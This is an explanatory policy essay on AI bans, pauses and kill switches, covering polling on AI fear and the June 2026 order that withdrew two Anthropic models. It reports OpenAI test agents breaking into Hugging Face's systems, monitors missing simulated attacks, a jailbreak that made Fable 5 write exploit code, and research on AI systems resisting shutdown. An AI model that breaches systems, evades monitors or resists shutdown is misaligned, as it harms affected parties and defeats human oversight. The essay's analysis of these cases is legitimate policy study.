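# Emergency Bans on AI: Public Alarm, Rushed Rules and Whether Shutting Systems Down Can Contain Them

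## What it means to ban, pause or shut down an AI system

When AI systems suddenly become more capable, a government can ban some of them, tell developers to pause before building the next ones, or order companies to shut down those already running. These measures raise the questions of whether governments panic at fast progress and write bad bans as a result, and whether shutting down a system still contains anything once similar capability runs in many places.

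In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was around 50 minutes in March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

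Those hours are a skilled person's working time, not the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, that METR predicts an AI will complete with a given reliability. At the reported rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Performance on work that is hard to grade lags behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

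Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the uncertainty is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of that estimate on trust.

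### Weights, inference and agents

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its predictions. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes months and an enormous number of chips, but someone with access to the finished file can copy it over a network in far less time. Most of the difficulty of shutting AI down comes from how much easier it is to copy a model than to train one.

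The weights of a hosted model stay on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send text to the model over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can later take down the download page but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The model produces a command, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. An agent can therefore leave behind files, new accounts, or software running on somebody else's server. Stopping inference prevents the agent from issuing new commands, but it does not stop programs the agent has already started.

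### What each measure stops

A ban is a legal rule that forbids people to build, release or use a class of AI systems. It works to the extent that people obey it or the state can catch those who don't. Because a ban applies to what people do, a computer already running a forbidden model keeps running it until somebody turns it off.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing or releasing more capable AI systems. It is meant to allow time for safety research, new laws and agreements between countries. Models and agents already in use keep running, so a pause does not address concerns about them.

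A shutdown stops a running system, as the June 2026 order did by taking two frontier models offline. A shutdown alone does not restrict future systems, so the same company could continue training a successor. A kill switch is a technical mechanism, prepared in advance, for shutting a system down on command. It has no legal force, and a company can build one without a law requiring it.

Bans, pauses and shutdowns appeal to different people. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the means of stopping their models, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop after a serious incident. It contains neither a ban nor a pause, so someone who opposes every ban could consistently vote for it. Its Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI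 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) as saying that AI is "going to keep advancing, and it should".

Bans, pauses and shutdowns all require lawmakers to define which systems a rule covers, and those definitions become outdated. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government revise its definitions every year, but at METR's rate, time horizons grow tenfold in that time.

### From the screen to the chip

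When someone submits a question in a chat window, the app attaches a credential that identifies the account and forwards the text to the developer's service. Software there checks the account, often screens the text for dangerous requests, and sends it to an available group of servers. The developer often rents these servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They are housed in a data centre, a building that supplies electricity, cooling and network links. Their AI chips hold the model's weights in memory and compute the answer a fragment of a word at a time. A large model does not fit on one chip, so several share the work. The fragments are then sent back to the user's screen. An agent repeats this process for every step of its task, perhaps thousands of times.

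Somebody can cut the connection at each of these places.

| Place | Who controls it | What a cut there stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or the employer that holds a company account | One user's requests and agents | All other use, and the same person under a new account |
| Developer's service | The developer | All use through that service | Copies that a cloud partner or anyone else serves |
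| Cloud provider | The cloud company | Everything the developer runs on the rented machines | Machines at other providers |
| Data centre | The building's operator and, behind it, the electricity supplier | Every machine in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Chip | The chip's owner, or a licensing body if the chip needs a licence to run | Any model on that chip | Chips without such a lock |

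Shutdowns are less precise at the lower levels. Closing an account affects one customer, while cutting the power to a data centre also shuts down any systems that unrelated businesses keep there. The upper levels exist only for hosted models. A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no account for a developer to close and no cloud provider, so a shutdown would have to act on that person, the electricity supply or the chip.

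Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. For developers, the AI Kill Switch Act sets out several degrees of intervention. A company might slow inference, restrict access, reduce the computing power behind a model, disable one capability, suspend the whole model or shut it down.

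Shutdown controls built into chips are mostly still a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, so that withholding the licence would cut off computing power. Axios reported that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against determined tampering. The countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. Chips already sold without it would not be affected.

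### What a working shutdown requires

Stopping a system is easier than containing the danger it poses, which requires that the harmful activity end and not carry on somewhere else. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) grant that the off switch is a practical and effective safeguard on known infrastructure. But they argue that the claim that people can always "just switch it off" also assumes that someone identifies the danger in time, traces it to components within reach, and interrupts them without creating a worse hazard. An older essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a meeting at the British foreign ministry, lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Together, the two accounts yield six conditions for a shutdown to contain a danger.

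1. Someone notices the danger in time. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten trials each, for its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. By Axios' account the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Responders must now pause the suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that is a judgement made with hindsight, about an attack the company already understood.

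2. Responders find the machines. For a hosted model the developer has an inventory. For copies on small machines there may be no list at all. Finding the right machine can also be a matter of diagnosis, since harm may come from several systems interacting while each one works as its designers intended.

3. Someone has authority over those machines. *Can't we just unplug it?* puts this as a question about the word "we": who is it that intends to unplug the system, and how do they agree? The AI Kill Switch Act answers for large American companies by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An official in Washington has little hold over the owner of a server in another country. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it still dangerously unclear who would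 pull the trigger, what the switch would shut off and when using it would be justified.

4. The order reaches all of them. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect, and they plan for the case in which somebody literally pulls the power supply on some of their machines. Good engineering of the ordinary kind thus works against the off switch. Axios makes the same point about strong AI systems, which run across many computers: "There's no single plug to pull."

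5. Stopping costs less than continuing. If a hospital or a bank depends on a model, switching it off does harm of its own, and the people who would suffer have a reason to resist. An organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system and still find that it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems lower the price, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have regulators consider moving dependent operations to a backup or to an earlier version of the model.

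6. The system does not soon return. Under the AI Kill Switch Act a company that receives an order must preserve the weights. Investigators need them, but it also means that the shutdown leaves the model intact and ready to restart. Copies in other hands are a harder matter, because an order to the developer does nothing to them. *Can't we just unplug it?* considers licensing and monitoring of computing power as a remedy for systems that copy themselves, and concludes that by the time one is at large this is probably too little, too late.

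Sienicki and Sienicki write a similar list as a formula, in which the capacity to intervene is a function of six factors:

C_int = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

L is the ability to locate the process, O is how well people can observe its behaviour, A is the availability of someone with authority, I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the parts, D is how far important functions depend on the system, and B is the independent fallback capacity. The variables have no units and f has no specified form, so the expression serves as a checklist and nobody can compute a score from it. Fallback capacity keeps essential services running during a shutdown, but it makes the shutdown harder if it consists of more copies of the dangerous system.

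None of the six conditions assumes that the system resists being shut down. A popular, useful and widely copied program could be very hard to withdraw even if it is entirely passive. In a separate, more technical literature, researchers study whether an AI might resist. They reason that a system will often do better at its task if nobody can interrupt it. Resistance would make the danger harder to notice and the copies harder to reach, and researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

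A partial shutdown is still useful, because switching off the original system can prevent further damage even when it can't undo what has happened or halt every copy. Speed matters as much as reach. Stopping nine machines in ten within a minute may do more good than a complete shutdown that takes a month, at least if the remaining machine can't quickly replace the others.

### The main positions

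What a government should do depends heavily on how often the six conditions hold, and people disagree about the right approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would act before anyone has proved the danger. Their bill, which Klaassen and Frazier cite as a sign of lawmakers' alarm, would ban artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Moran and his Democratic co-sponsor, Ted Lieu, want a targeted emergency stop rather than a general ban, and Lieu is pressing Congress to pass their bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer warns against bans driven by fear, which he calls technopanic, and wants lawmakers to deal with harms as they appear. Sienicki and Sienicki would also prepare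 for containment to fail by preserving the people, knowledge, institutions and infrastructure that a society needs to recover.

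## Whether fear of AI has produced panic and rushed lawmaking

Thierer warned against bans driven by fear before any of the AI systems now in dispute existed. In a 2013 law-review article, he used the word "technopanic" to describe intense public, political and academic reactions to new media and technologies. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) applied the idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, when most people knew AI as a chatbot.

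### The technopanic argument

The argument is that fear of AI leads to poorly considered laws. Campaigners describe human extinction in vivid terms, news outlets compete for the most alarming headline, and legislators face a frightened public and a set of drastic proposals. On this view, fear displaces discussion of trade-offs, and the resulting rules discourage useful work as well as dangerous work.

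Weiss-Blatt and colleagues trace this pattern through 2022 and 2023. In June 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that the company's language model was sentient. In February 2023 the *New York Times* put a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot on its front page. Open letters about extinction followed that spring, and by June *Time* had run a cover about the end of humanity. Their main example is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called for a halt to all large training runs and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In their view, such writing tends to ignore the downsides of the controls it proposes.

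They also grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. This matters because Thierer's definition is based on the intensity of a reaction and leaves out the size of the danger. Evacuating a city before a hurricane, for example, is also an intense public and political reaction.

Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, predict that fear of a new tool starts low while only specialists know about it, climbs as alarmists and threatened industries win over journalists and politicians, and falls once the public starts using the tool and likes it. People then move on to another fear. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members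 from making recordings, and a poll found 73% of Americans in favour of legal action against the union. In May 2023, Grady and Castro advised lawmakers to put rules on generative AI on hold until the hysteria passed.

Their history covers books, recorded sound and film, where people mostly feared harm to morals and lost work. Because it includes only panics that came to little, it can't show how often public fear of a technology turns out to be right. A list that included asbestos and leaded petrol would show that some fears were justified. The musicians also ended their ban in return for royalties, which suggests that at least one of their complaints had merit.

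### The case that the fear is proportionate

Since those two papers came out, both the people raising the alarm and their reasons have changed. In April 2026, Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model to a small group of companies, and U.S. officials concluded that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was a national security risk. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. By October, even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

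Anyone who thinks the danger is real can reply to Thierer that alarm is the appropriate response. One politician whom Common Dreams quoted in September put it as a matter of odds: even a 5% chance of an AI-made bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue hacker crashing the economy is too much, so the country needs a pause. A simple way to write down the disagreement is that a pause is worthwhile if

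(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the pause, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss and C the cost of pausing. The politician supplied p₀ and described L. Technopanic critics talk mostly about C. Neither side gets far without p₁, because a pause that leaves the danger where it was is a pure cost, however frightening the danger.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, called warnings from inside the industry a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A company might ask for regulation to burden its smaller rivals, but that motive is less likely to explain warnings from employees who give up their jobs. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly,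 according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On November 24 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

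Sincere warnings can still be wrong. If the alarm were panic rather than a justified response, the fear would exceed what the evidence supports, rise sharply with the news and then fade, and produce laws that nobody had deliberated over.

### Does the fear outrun the evidence?

No one has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, so no one can say how much the perceived risk differs from the real one. Informed opinion is the nearest substitute for a measurement. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. If his estimate is even roughly right, public worry is reasonable.

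How worried the public appears depends a great deal on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a higher figure in its headline. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Frightening events in September may explain part of the gap. But people can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat without thinking it likely, so a reader who sees only the 73% will overestimate how many Americans expect extinction.

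Jain's poll also contains the best evidence against panic. Only 6% of the voters listed AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction possible without ranking AI as important, which is odd but isn't panic. The poll predates the July break-in and the resignations, so the 6% may well have grown since. Voters expressed more urgency in a Fox News poll from the same month. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 40% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. Apparently, voters consider the issue pressing when a pollster asks about it but seldom raise it themselves.

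People also seem to be selective about which AI dangers they fear. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. If people had simply absorbed the headlines about extinction, most would probably have been more concerned about autonomous agents.

### What people want done

Support for bans and pauses also seems to depend on how the question is worded. In a survey on expert-level and superhuman AI by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in development until safety is proven. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News'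 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people who support a pause therefore seem likely to accept a slowdown if offered that option.

In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and "no regulation" lost every time. The institute wants such standards and chose the alternatives, but its finding agrees with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

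*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted between September 24 and 28 by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but this does not mean they wanted a ban.

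A majority of voters already thought AI was moving too fast in January, before any of the year's alarms. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% said so about the use of AI in a Fox News survey that month. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said so about its development in May. These two figures and the 64% are not evidence that concern rose in spring and eased by autumn, because the three pollsters sampled different groups, and Fox and YouGov asked different questions.

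### Did opinion jump with the news?

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether public alarm about AI has grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned or the reverse. Its latest poll surveyed 3,488 adults in June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac both ask whether AI does more harm than good, Gallup in general and Quinnipiac in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's spring figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful source for measuring change because its researchers went back to the same people.

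| Answer | Before 2026 | During 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March, 53% in September |
| AI's effect on the U.S. will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | | 42% in February–March, 39% in June–July |
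| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | | 65% in February–March, 68% in June–July |

Public concern about AI jumped in 2023. Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points in the year after ChatGPT came out. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival, a figure YouGov had tracked for six years.

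About half of what Grady and Castro predicted then came true. Gallup's measure fell nine points in two years, and worry about extinction faded too. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey in late 2024. But Pew's measure never came down, and Gallup's returned to its starting level, whereas the predicted cycle allows only small relapses.

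The return also started too early for the events of 2026 to explain it. By March 30, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac's figure then moved from 55% to 53% by late September, a period that included the Mythos preview in April, the June order, the Hugging Face break-in and the first resignations.

Annenberg's panel found something similar. Its researchers interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July, a period that included Mythos and the June order. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4), so it may not have changed. The interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the July incident, so the panel doesn't measure the incident's effect on opinion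 or any change in the autumn.

Public alarm may have risen in September, judging by the titles of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which came out after a week of public warnings. But according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among American liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If frightening news were enough to cause panic, conservatives should have become more worried too. The rise may partly reflect AI becoming a party issue, rather than a response to evidence, with a Republican administration siding with the industry in the argument about slowing down.

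Worry about jobs probably explains more of the public's souring on AI than fear of rogue agents does. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, concern about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%, and it kept climbing in years when older people's concern barely changed. Young adults are familiar with chatbots, so this counts against the idea that familiarity reduces fear. There is some support for that idea in Annenberg's survey, where 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But people who dislike a technology tend to avoid it, so causation could run in either direction.

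### From alarm to bills

The AI Kill Switch Act at first looks like a clear case of lawmaking driven by news coverage. Lieu introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and his office mentioned OpenAI's rogue models in the headline of its announcement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* also described the bill as coming days after a model went rogue.

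However, the bill was drafted before the scandal. Every page of the U.S. House of Representatives draft is stamped July 13, 2026, 1:07 p.m., eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. According to Roll Call, Hugging Face reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent in the week of July 13. Lieu's staff therefore had a complete text before the public could connect OpenAI to the attack, though the incident gave the sponsors an occasion to present it and most likely an audience.

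That rules out only one kind of haste. A stamp shows when somebody printed a version, but not how long the drafters had been working or whether Mythos and the June order had prompted them to start. A text written before an incident can also fit it badly. The draft's shutdown power covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI described the break-in as something that happened during an internal evaluation. A lawyer for the company could argue that the bill doesn't cover the case its sponsors used to promote it. The government's lawyer would answer that the test stopped being structured once the agents were inside somebody else's servers. The sponsors could have settled the point by adding a sentence in the ten days between the draft and the introduction.

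The drafters also gave the department 90 days to define which companies and systems the law covers and to write the rules for them, which is quick for a subject this technical. But they included appeals, review by a federal court and a duty to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, safeguards that people acting in a panic would usually leave out.

More drastic bills had appeared by September 8, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on proposals in the United States, including the Sanders–Casar bill, and in Britain. A week later Senator Chris Van Hollen said it was time to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place, and other politicians cited the whistleblowers when they called for a pause. New York's City Council held a hearing on AI safety on October 5, while supporters of restrictions held up signs outside.

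By early December, neither the AI Kill Switch Act, the Sanders–Casar bill nor the British proposal to ban superintelligence had become law. When Lieu introduced his bill, Roll Call noted that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework, which left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Voter opposition doesn't explain Congress's inaction, since Gallup had already found majority support for government regulation and independent testing in 2025. If fear reliably led to rushed laws, Congress would likely have passed at least one in 2026. Defenders of the technopanic argument can fairly answer that the year isn't a complete test, because state legislatures move faster, alarming rhetoric can also redirect research money and company priorities, and lawmakers could take up the drastic bills already drafted after a worse incident.

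### The votes against data centres

The restrictive laws that voters made in 2026 applied to data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres on local ballots in 10 states on November 3, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, November 2026).

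The Annenberg panel suggests that these votes are not clear evidence of an AI panic. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between winter and summer, while opinion of AI itself stayed flat. Among the same individuals, opposition rose by 12.5 points (confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so the increase is real.

Concern about electricity bills is a likely reason for opposition to AI data centres. Texas Scorecard (2026) reported that 65% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March survey opposed an AI data centre in their community. Asked for reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The November campaigns made the same complaints and added air pollution. Households can check their power bills, so it would be misleading to describe this opposition as fear that goes beyond the evidence. Some voters surely hoped to slow AI by blocking data centres, but the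 polls provide no evidence that they were the majority.

### The Trump administration's turn

The executive branch changed its mind fastest. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order that companies test new models for safety and share the results with the government. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That June the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the spring of 2026 Trump officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

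After officials saw what Mythos could do, the administration returned to something close to the Biden policy it had abolished. By early May, according to Platformer, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and was discussing an executive order that might set up formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, which the renamed institute would examine.

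Platformer calls the new mood "a mild panic", and the process was somewhat confused. One group of officials was removing Anthropic's products from government after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, while another was trying to get agencies more access to Mythos. But the fear had a specific basis that the government could check, because the National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products and could see how well it worked. Alarm about hacking also did not turn into support for a general slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders report that in October Trump was still resisting one, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

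Critics of the review plan raised a concern familiar to technopanic writers, that officials could block the release of models whose answers they considered "woke", or extract favours from companies waiting for approval. A legislature can at least debate such risks before it grants the power. But the Commerce Department needed no new statute to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it lifted them later that month.

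## The June 2026 order that took two frontier models offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government had caused a company to withdraw a model from the general public.

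### From a phone call to a worldwide withdrawal

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get Fable 5 to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

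*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reconstructs the events of the next day, a Friday. Officials spent hours early that day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. According to a company source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without providing details. The models were still online when the deadline passed. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

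The 90-minute deadline therefore came from a phone call. Fortune (2026) described it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order, but the letter containing the order arrived almost three hours after that deadline. Anthropic did not meet the informal deadline, but it obeyed the written order within five hours. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, which the phone call apparently did not.

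Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models, wherever that person was, and made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that they would have to be taken offline and called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

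### An export licence as an off switch

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American goods and technologies need an export licence. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under a related rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so export law could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

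The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg published a copy on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In October, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) still described the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. In the letter, Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

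The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including British and Canadian users. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to worries about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on those grounds.

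More fundamentally, using a hosted model may not legally be an export at all, since the weights stay where they are. The bureau's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled form of a program as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written the day before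 Bloomberg published the letter, was more favorable to the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thought some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But the letter turned out to restrict the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

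Members of Congress also asked what the order was based on. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, which tests the department had relied on, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later, so he apparently supported a power to stop models but wanted the government to explain its use.

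According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he described as the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A U.S. official likewise told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but neither official gave any results.

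Companies had little reason to expect the licence requirement imposed by the June 12 letter. On June 2, Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409, which set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The letter did not breach the order, because that clause leaves powers under other laws untouched.

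### Sacks's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Once And Future Fable* (2026). Sacks argued that because Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, anyone with an account could use Mythos's hacking abilities if the guardrails failed. He said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated such a failure, and that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

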